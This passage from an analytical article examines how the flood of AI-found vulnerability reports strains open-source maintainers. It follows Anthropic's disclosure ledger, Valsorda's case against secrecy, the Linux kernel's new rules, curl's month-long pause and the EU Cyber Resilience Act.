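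The complaint about who does the work is stronger, because Google relies on FFmpeg and can afford to fix what it finds. FFmpeg's developers asked people who report flaws to send patches as well, a demand Slashdot summed up in the headline "FFmpeg To Google: Fund Us or Stop Sending Bugs". Slashdot also reports that Nick Wellnhofer resigned as maintainer of libxml2, a library in all major web browsers, because of the unpaid work that security reports caused.

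Security researchers reply that the flaw exists whether or not they report it, and that users need to know about it. Paxton-Fear adds that a deadline lets people stop using an unpatched program. This is a good reason to publish eventually, but Project Zero introduced its deadlines because software makers responded slowly to reports or ignored them. FFmpeg's developers did neither, so they needed a patch or money from Google.

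### What it means that 12% are patched

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* shows how far patching can fall behind reporting.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerabilities reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Anthropic describes all the reported vulnerabilities as "disclosed". Alan Coopersmith, an Oracle engineer, explained on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source vulnerabilities, that this means Anthropic has told the maintainers, not the public.

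The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled in just over five months, while the number without a known patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. On average, the number of reported flaws grew by 21 a day and the number patched by about three.

This does not mean that 88% of the reports were wrong. There are several reasons why a reported flaw may have no known patch:

- The report may be new. Anthropic's ledger contains findings from 31 October that it had already reported by 2 November.
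- The maintainers may not have read it. They had responded to 3,635 of the reports (71%), which leaves 1,452 without an answer.
- They may have accepted it and still be working on a fix.
- They may consider it harmless, outside their threat model or false.
- They may have fixed it without Anthropic noticing, or before Anthropic wrote to them. Garrity found several entries with a patch older than the report. In a case involving OpenSSL, another company, AISLE, had found the flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

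Recent reports can explain only part of the gap between reports and patches. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 reports made by 22 May, 967 of those reports would still have had no known patch after more than five months. The true number may be lower, because Anthropic later discounted many reports as duplicates and some of those may date from May.

Better preparation might help. By mid-November, maintainers had fixed more than half of the flaws from the GitHub and Microsoft pilot, though the pilot involved only a few projects.

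A patch doesn't protect users until they install it. In February 2026, after Anthropic announced more than 500 high-severity findings, Joe Malcolm wrote on oss-security that he had checked the three Anthropic described as examples. None seemed to have a CVE number, and two of the fixes did not seem to be in any release. He asked whether the other findings followed the same pattern, and whether the maintainers might disagree about how much they mattered. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* summarises the discussion.

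Eli Schwartz then pointed to a change in OpenSC, a smart card library and the subject of one of the examples. A developer had proposed replacing a text-handling function, partly because code scanners and CVE reporters flagged it. Schwartz took this as an attempt to reduce the number of reports, not necessarily to make OpenSC safer. If he is right, a report can lead to a patch even when it does not convince the maintainers.

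Anthropic's definitions also leave unclear whether a "patched" flaw has been fixed in a release. The dashboard counts a flaw as patched when maintainers have "created and released" a fix, but the glossary requires only that a patch has "landed", which could mean it is in the source code but not yet released. In a project with two releases a year, users could wait months for the fix.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, on top of $4 million in earlier donations. The credits cover the use of Claude, which may speed up writing and testing patches, but they don't pay volunteers to take time off work to review those patches.

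### How a hash proves that a finding existed

The fingerprints in Anthropic's ledger let the company prove later that it had a finding on its list, without revealing the flaw now. Each fingerprint is a hash, a fixed-length number that a function computes from a text of any length. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the text from the hash, or to find two texts with the same hash.

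For an invented finding in tinypic, the process would work as follows.

1. Anthropic writes down the finding in a standard format, with the fields in alphabetical order and no spaces between them, so that the same facts always produce exactly the same text. A much shortened version might be:

```
{"bug_class":"oob-read","location":"load.c:63","project":"tinypic"}
```

2. It computes the hash with a function called SHA-3-512, which gives 128 hexadecimal digits, and publishes it in the ledger with a date. Outsiders can see that Anthropic has committed itself to some text, but not which project it concerns.
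3. It sends the report to tinypic's maintainers. The ledger now also shows the status, the discovery date and the severity ratings.
4. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic reveals the project, the type of bug and the text from step 1.
5. Anyone can compute the hash of that text and compare it with the one in the ledger. If they match, Anthropic hasn't changed a single character.

An attacker could guess the shortened text by computing the hash for every plausible combination of project, bug type and line number until one matched. The real text is much harder to guess because, according to Anthropic, it also contains the finding's identifier, exact times, a description, steps to reproduce the failure and a hash of the file that triggers it.

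A matching hash proves only that Anthropic had written this description of the bug, not that the bug is real. It doesn't prove the date either, because the ledger's dates come from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash. Independent evidence of the date requires an old copy of the ledger that already contains the hash.

Anthropic says it never removes a finding's published hash. Otherwise, a company could publish thousands of guesses and quietly delete the wrong ones. Withdrawn findings stay visible, so outsiders can count them, but if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, they see only its hash and date. They cannot tell whether the finding was a false positive or Anthropic only corrected a typo in the report, since any edit creates a new hash.

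The ledger helps people hold Anthropic to its word, but it doesn't help a phone maker prepare for a fix. Google's early notice helps with preparation because it names the affected product, but it doesn't commit Google to any particular description of the flaw.

### When a deadline passes without a fix

When a Project Zero deadline passes, the team makes its private entry for the flaw public, including the technical description. If a software maker says it won't issue a patch, Project Zero publishes the entry as an ordinary bug without waiting for the deadline. It includes its own assessment of the software maker's answer, so a company that dismisses a report too quickly risks being corrected in public.

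Anthropic has been less strict about the 90-day deadline. About three weeks after the dashboard's launch in May, Garrity counted ten findings that were past the deadline and still unpublished, with another 168 due within a month. In November Anthropic acknowledged that it still had unpublished, overdue reports of high and critical severity, but did not say how many. It gave the maintainers concerned another 30 days and said that it would then publish the reports on its dashboard.

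This leniency has probably spared some volunteers a crisis, but maintainers who have seen Anthropic let 90 days pass have little reason to believe it will enforce a 30-day deadline. Meanwhile, users of the affected software have had no warning. If Anthropic does enforce the deadline, it may publish many serious unfixed flaws at once. Project Zero's evidence that missed deadlines do little harm comes from a few cases a year, so we can infer little from it about the effects of releasing many at once.

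A disclosure deadline can also be explicitly flexible. CPANSec, the security group for Perl's public archive of libraries, cut its default disclosure deadline from 28 to 14 days in April 2026 because AI tools had made it faster to find vulnerabilities. It calls the 14 days a recommendation and works with maintainers who need longer. Some library authors were still unhappy with the change.

Some maintainers would prefer no private period at all. Jeremy Stanley wrote on oss-security in April that he was tempted to assume others could easily find any flaw discovered with a language model's help, and to stop handling such reports in secret. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Coopersmith (2026) replied that other maintainers receiving similarly large numbers of reports seemed to agree, and gave the Linux kernel as an example. The finder's 30-day or 90-day deadline is irrelevant if a project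 fixes AI-found flaws in public.

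## Whether reports should stay secret, and what maintainers now accept

Stanley mentioned in passing on a mailing list wanting to stop handling AI-found flaws in secret. In June 2026 Filippo Valsorda, a maintainer of the Go programming language and former lead of its security team, published a full argument for much the same idea.

### Valsorda's argument

Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, starts with ordinary bug reports and suggestions. Maintainers stay sane by treating each one as "a present, not an obligation", which they may use or ignore. Valsorda used to teach new team members that vulnerability reports were the exception. The argument that they no longer are goes roughly like this:

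1. A private report gave the project insight into a flaw that few people could have found. It also gave the project confidentiality, so that it could release a fix before attackers had an exploit. In return the project owed the reporter a quick reply, an investigation and public credit.
2. Language models are now as good as almost any security researcher, and anyone can run them. The insight is no longer scarce.
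3. The hard part is working out which findings are real, and a stranger can't help much with that.
4. Attackers can ask their own model, so confidentiality protects users much less than it did.
5. Projects therefore no longer owe these reports special treatment.

Valsorda says the conclusion "might" be true and finds it uncomfortable. It concerns what a project owes the reporter. A project still has to protect its users, which Valsorda thinks now means sorting findings, fixing flaws fast, preventing new ones, and probably running a model on the code routinely.

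Stenberg agrees that users come first but concludes that curl can't ignore vulnerability reports. A flaw endangers users no matter how many people could have found it. No law forces curl to fix anything, he writes, but stopping would damage the project's reputation, and some of its developers sell support contracts that include secure releases. These are reasons to fix flaws, so a maintainer could accept all of them and still decide that reporters aren't entitled to a prompt answer.

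### How scarce the findings still are

Valsorda's second premise was not quite true when it was written. In a footnote to "anyone", Valsorda writes "Sort of" and predicts that freely available models will catch up in one to three months. But the best restricted models also improve in the meantime, so their users may still find flaws that nobody else can. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that in August most customers could get findings and patches from Claude Mythos 5 but couldn't give the model instructions themselves. The computer scientists whose warning Zorz reported doubt that such restrictions will help, because general-purpose models keep getting stronger.

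People with similar tools don't always find the same flaws, either. The scan of curl with Claude Mythos Preview in May produced one confirmed vulnerability. Later that month, Stenberg expected curl's vulnerability total for 2026 to reach 30 by midyear, and by mid-November it was 81. Developers may have introduced some of these flaws after May, but the scan must have missed many that other people found later. The OSS Scanner findings in November included five vulnerabilities, even though curl had already received hundreds of AI-assisted reports.

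So a single run of a good model doesn't give a maintainer everything outsiders know. The premise is more convincing for outsiders as a group. If hundreds of people search curl with AI tools, the project will probably hear about most easy-to-find flaws from somebody, and it loses little by annoying any one person.

Valsorda's third premise is that a project's security inbox contains about the same proportion of useful material as a model's output. This fits curl's figures fairly well, since about 15% of ordinary reports and 11% of OSS Scanner's claimed vulnerabilities were real vulnerabilities.

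Some outsiders do help with the sorting. In September Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a serious flaw in how curl handles uploads over HTTP/2, an earlier version of the web protocol described above. The report included a complete environment for reproducing the failure, and curl's security team confirmed the flaw within hours. The security firm AISLE has found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, and its employees have written several dozen changes to the code. Valsorda makes an exception for people the maintainers already trust, and AISLE is a good example, but new researchers can earn that trust only if somebody reads their first report.

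Collina, a Node.js maintainer, also describes in Adventures in Nodeland paying much more attention to a report after noticing a human behind it. That is understandable, but a correct report from an unattended AI agent may then get less attention than a wrong one from a polite person.

### What duplicates say about secrecy

If several reporters find the same flaw within days, an attacker could probably have found it too. Duplicate reports are therefore the best public evidence for Valsorda's fourth premise, though nobody seems to have published good statistics on them.

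Collina gets 20 to 40 reports a week and adds that "we usually receive 3-5 duplicates". If that is the weekly total, duplicates make up between 7.5% and 25% of the reports, and most findings would have a single reporter. If it means three to five extra copies of each finding, every finding arrives four to six times, so a week's reports describe only about three to ten different problems and hardly any of them would be secret. Either way, most of the reports fall outside the project's threat model, so many of the duplicates are probably repeated false alarms, which waste a maintainer's time but don't show that attackers can find the real flaws.

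How much duplication weakens secrecy also depends on how long a flaw has to stay secret. If somebody else finds it with probability q in any given week, the chance that nobody has found it after t weeks is

(1 − q)ᵗ.

If others had a 15% chance of finding the flaw each week (an invented value for q), keeping the report private would usually work for a week but not for 90 days. The flaw would still be unknown to others in 85% of cases after one week, but in only 12% after 13 weeks (about 90 days).

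This assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. If instead half are easy, with a 30% chance of rediscovery each week, and nobody else ever finds the other half, the project sees the same 15% of duplicates in the first week. But after 13 weeks, about half of the flaws are still secret, including every hard one. A maintainer who sees many duplicates may conclude that AI-found flaws in general are public knowledge, when only the easy ones are.

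Valsorda adds that attackers probably find it as hard as defenders do to tell real findings from false ones. But an attacker can often test a finding by trying the attack on a copy of the program, and needs only one that works. Maintainers have to judge every report, including those about bugs that nobody will ever be able to exploit.

### The Linux kernel's rules

Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, reached a similar view before Valsorda. When he announced a test version of Linux in May 2026, he wrote that AI reports had made the private security list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great but they're making the security* (2026). Different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools, and list members spent their time forwarding reports or explaining that somebody had fixed the bug a week or a month earlier.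 Torvalds argued that secrecy made the duplication worse because reporters could not see each other's reports.

Torvalds had proposed the idea on the kernel's mailing list on 6 May, as a simple rule that any security bug found by AI is public. Greg Kroah-Hartman agreed two days later because of all the duplicates. He also argued that AI companies feed their models' output back into later models, which makes it "totally public". That second argument is weak, because a company that keeps a conversation for training hasn't published it, and two people can find the same bug with the same model even if the company keeps nothing.

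Peisach (2026), in a reply to both, objected that a bug can be public in theory while hardly anyone knows about it, and that announcing it draws the attention of people who would never have looked. Peisach's example was Dirty Frag, a kernel flaw whose finders published it with its own web address before there was a patch or a CVE number. The example is imperfect because someone had reportedly already broken the agreed secrecy, and the announcement included code that demonstrated the flaw. Torvalds and Kroah-Hartman wanted to publish the description of a bug but not a full reproducer.

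Peisach's better point is that the person who used AI might have found the bug without it. Whether others can find a bug depends on the bug and their tools, not on how the first reporter found it. By that reasoning, a bug that an expert found by hand is just as public if a common model could find it too. Valsorda's argument applies to both cases, but the kernel's rule treats them differently. The kernel's developers can't easily check whether a reporter used AI, so a reporter who wants secrecy has a reason not to mention using it.

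The kernel's developers adopted the new rules within a week of Torvalds's proposal, and Tarreau (2026) described them as imperfect but good enough to start with. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now states that anyone who used AI assistance to identify a bug "must treat it as public", because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Torvalds had limited this argument to "more or less standard AI tools", but the published rule covers all AI tools. The argument may not hold for a flaw that only a restricted model can find.

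The rules still protect the most dangerous detail, the reproducer. The reporter says that one exists and sends it only if a maintainer asks. The rules are less clear about the rest of the report. Under one passage, the report is expected to go to a public list, while under another, AI assistants should send the patch to the maintainers and the list, but the report and reproducer only to the maintainers. The patch is public either way, and a capable attacker can often work out the flaw from it.

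Every security report must identify the exact affected versions, describe the problem and the conditions under which it occurs, and provide a way to reproduce it. For AI-assisted reports there are further demands:

- a short summary at the start, in plain text
- consequences that the reporter can verify, judged against the kernel's published threat model
- a reproducer that the reporter has tested thoroughly
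- a proposed fix that the reporter has also tested

Maintainers may ignore reports that don't meet these demands. They may also drop a report if the sender can't discuss it. This addresses the problem Robinson described of people reporting flaws they can't explain.

The demands make sense as a way to save time, but they will exclude some real vulnerabilities. According to the documentation, a bug that nobody can reproduce is by definition not exploitable, which is too strong because some bugs depend on rare timing. A maintainer might try to trigger such a bug ten times and see nothing, while an attacker can try a million times. The documentation also suggests not reporting a bug in a file with a single maintainer and no changes for over a year, since it probably has few users. That will often be right, but some old code stays unchanged because it works.

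Kroah-Hartman has also sought to end a whole series of reports by having the code deleted. According to OpenNET's *Latest Linux kernel releases* (2026), he asked Torvalds on 27 November to delete the vme_user driver. It had no users left, but language models kept finding "security bugs" in it. Deleting unused code requires no triage, and it helps anyone who might have been running the driver without knowing it.

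### The strain on curl and its month off

curl's maintainers came to public handling later than the kernel's, and mostly out of exhaustion. On 14 May 2026, a public holiday in Sweden, the project received 18 security reports within 24 hours. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*, notes that two years earlier this would have been two months' worth. At the 1.5 to 12 hours of combined work that a report took in 2025, that one day brought between 27 and 216 hours of work.

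In "The pressure", a post from later that month, Stenberg writes that reports average more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. For each real vulnerability, he has to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, find out when the mistake entered the code and write a public advisory, while answering the reporter and the rest of the team. The next release already had twelve vulnerabilities pending, a record for the project.

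Stenberg already worked at least 50 hours a week on curl by choice. Now he was working more than ever, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. He also worried about his teammates. He writes that they could in principle ignore the reports, but they feel responsible for software that runs on so many devices. He asked companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers, but didn't expect much to change.

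The team then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. Its HackerOne page asked people to come back in August. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* and the posts before it, Stenberg (2026) recalls only one report that arrived anyway, sent to his private email, which he ignored. Within days the maintainers felt relieved. They reviewed changes that had been waiting, worked on neglected code and took time off.

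The pause conflicted with curl's role in the CVE system, because organisations that assign CVE numbers must respond to certain critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours. When somebody pointed this out before July, Stenberg replied that curl could ignore the reports anyway, since the organisation above it in the CVE programme could assign a number in an emergency. No emergency came up. The rule didn't prevent the pause, but this one case doesn't show how the CVE programme would respond if many projects did the same.

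Stenberg thinks the month went fine and was perhaps the project's best decision in a long while. No new company signed up for the uninterrupted support he offered to paying customers. He concludes that commercial users weren't worried, but they may not have noticed. He says it is too early to know whether attackers benefited, though he would be surprised if they had.

As a rough estimate, the pause delayed reports of about five vulnerabilities by half a month on average, assuming curl would otherwise have received 31 reports in July and confirmed its usual 15%. Most of the vulnerabilities would have been minor. But Tong reported the serious HTTP/2 flaw only six and a half weeks after the pause ended, and a similar report in early July would have waited almost a month unless the finder had reached the team another way.

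Pausing reports for a month was clearly worthwhile for the maintainers' health, but it did not reduce the number of reports. Other security teams Stenberg belongs to saw little or no slowdown in July, and by late October he described curl's key maintainers as overloaded again. Valsorda first thought the pause went too far, but came to doubt that answering reports was the best use of maintainers' time. Several other projects also took a break.

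### Minor flaws in curl are now public

Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities as ordinary public issues on GitHub. It handles only high and critical ones privately, through HackerOne. A researcher who is unsure of the severity can start on HackerOne, where the team estimates it. If it is low or medium, the team closes and publishes the report there and asks the researcher to resubmit it on GitHub.

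On GitHub, a maintainer first labels the issue as awaiting assessment. Anyone may comment on whether it is a vulnerability and how serious it is. The team then changes the label to none, low or medium, and reconsiders if somebody has a convincing objection. It merges a fix as soon as one works. People also write the advisory, including the CVE number, in public, but curl sends the details to the CVE database only when it releases the fixed version, perhaps several weeks later.

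Stenberg writes that the flood of reports was the only cause of the change. He doesn't expect public reports to take less work, but he hopes more people will share the work. He also hopes for better fixes. Whenever curl announces vulnerabilities, "an army of AI-using researchers" searches the fixes for omissions and the rest of the code for similar mistakes. If they can do this before a release, curl may not have to correct its fixes afterwards. Linux distributions can also pick up fixes earlier.

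It is too early to tell whether outsiders will share the work. The 45 findings from OSS Scanner were a discouraging early test, since Stenberg credits curl's maintainers with the initial verdicts. He also had to file the findings himself, and spread them over several days to spare the team.

Stenberg admits that attackers get "a slightly longer window of opportunity", which is worse for users. Valsorda's third premise counts against openness here. If finding possible flaws is easy and sorting them is hard, the valuable information is the maintainers' verdict, which curl publishes on GitHub. An attacker can then skip hundreds of reports and examine only the few labelled low or medium. Meanwhile, a company whose security software relies on the CVE database hears nothing until the release. The risk is limited because the team judges these flaws hard to exploit or not very harmful.

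Somebody might also publish a serious flaw because they think it is minor. Stenberg considers this unlikely because researchers rarely understate flaws, but not every researcher finds out what a bug can do. An attack on the HTTP/2 flaw would most likely have caused a crash, and a malicious server could run its own code on the user's machine only under a long list of conditions. A less thorough reporter might have seen only the crash, and would then have had good reason to post the bug publicly, since curl seldom counts such crashes as vulnerabilities.

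Curl's handling of that flaw shows what private reporting can still achieve. Tong reported it on 15 September, before the new policy. The team shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six, announced about a week beforehand that a serious fix was coming, and warned Linux distributions and paying customers in advance. The details stayed private until the fix came out on 14 October, 29 days after the report. That is one day less than Anthropic's new deadline for serious flaws. Stenberg's account mentions no other reporter, so this flaw may well have been one of the hard ones that stay secret.

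### Slow updates and the case for secrecy

Many people hesitate to give up secrecy because users install updates slowly. Apple, for example, includes curl in its operating systems but has never used a very recent version, according to Stenberg. A large American power infrastructure company asked him to update an old copy of the curl library that it had found on a Windows computer. He couldn't, because an unknown application had installed the file and only that application's maker could safely replace it. More generally, Zorz notes that an application built from many open-source components may need a patch and a new release for each of them in turn.

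But slow updates justify some kinds of secrecy better than others. Keeping a report private until the fix is released mostly benefits people who update quickly. Suppose tinypic's developers discuss a flaw publicly for 30 days before they release the fix. A user who installs the fix 2 days after its release is exposed to a publicly known flaw for 32 days instead of 2, a sixteenfold increase. A user who takes 150 days to install it is exposed for 180 days instead of 150, an increase of only a fifth.

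Users who are slow to update would benefit more if the details stayed private after the release. Several finders already wait before publishing them. Anthropic waits 45 days and will soon wait 30. This delay, too, protects users less than it once did, because anyone can see an open-source project's patch. If researchers can find related mistakes by giving curl's patches to a model, attackers can use the same method to work out what a patch corrected.

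Private handling is therefore easiest to justify for a serious flaw that few people can find, and only if the project fixes it quickly. The kernel's rules for bugs that aren't yet public reflect this. Once developers have a sound fix, they may hold it back for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, but only for testing and a coordinated rollout. At the invented rediscovery rate of 15% a week, there would be a 72% chance that nobody else found the flaw in those 14 days.

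Peisach suggested that the kernel's rule on AI-found bugs might be temporary, because a program contains only a finite number of bugs. If models soon find most of the old ones, fewer reports will arrive and projects could handle them privately again. But curl's developers make about 11 changes a day, the kernel's developers make many more, and some of these changes introduce new bugs. A project that checks each change with a good model before releasing it, as Valsorda recommends, has a better chance of receiving few enough reports to handle privately.

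### What European law requires

The law now also governs how some open-source organisations handle vulnerabilities. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act introduces the "open-source software steward", which the European Commission describes as a legal person that systematically supports the development of open-source software intended for commercial use, and ensures its viability, without placing it on the market. OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* names the Apache Software Foundation as a very probable steward. The curl project can't be a steward because it is not a legal entity, though a company that supports its development might be.

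Since 11 September 2026, stewards have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in this software, to the extent that they help develop it. They must also report severe security incidents that affect the systems they provide for its development. Manufacturers must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of such a case (TechInformed, *Manufacturers face 24-hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September*, 2026), and the same presumably applies to stewards.

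Press coverage can make the new duties sound broader than they are. TNW listed a cybersecurity policy and cooperation with the authorities alongside the reporting duty that was about to start, but according to Sorena's *FAQ item index*, the other two duties start on 11 December 2027. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* tells "all entities" to report exploited flaws, although the Commission says the law generally excludes open-source software that its makers don't monetise.

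The law therefore changes little about AI-generated bug reports for now. TechTarget notes that the reporting duty excludes routine bugs and flaws that developers patch before anyone exploits them. A bug report is not evidence that anyone is exploiting the flaw, so a steward who receives 45 findings from a scanner has nothing to report to the authorities unless one of the flaws turns out to be exploited. Stewards also face no administrative fines.

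From December 2027, a steward's written policy will have to promote the effective handling of vulnerabilities. The article on stewards sets no deadline for answering a report, and the policy may allow for the nature of the organisation. A month-long pause like curl's would probably need a good explanation, but the article does not rule it out.

Lawmakers wanted to keep unfixed flaws confidential. National response teams pass reports of exploited vulnerabilities to their counterparts in other countries, but they may delay this while a coordinated disclosure is under way. If no fix or other protection exists, they may share the information only with those who need to know. These rules can't keep a flaw confidential if a steward discusses it on a public issue tracker.
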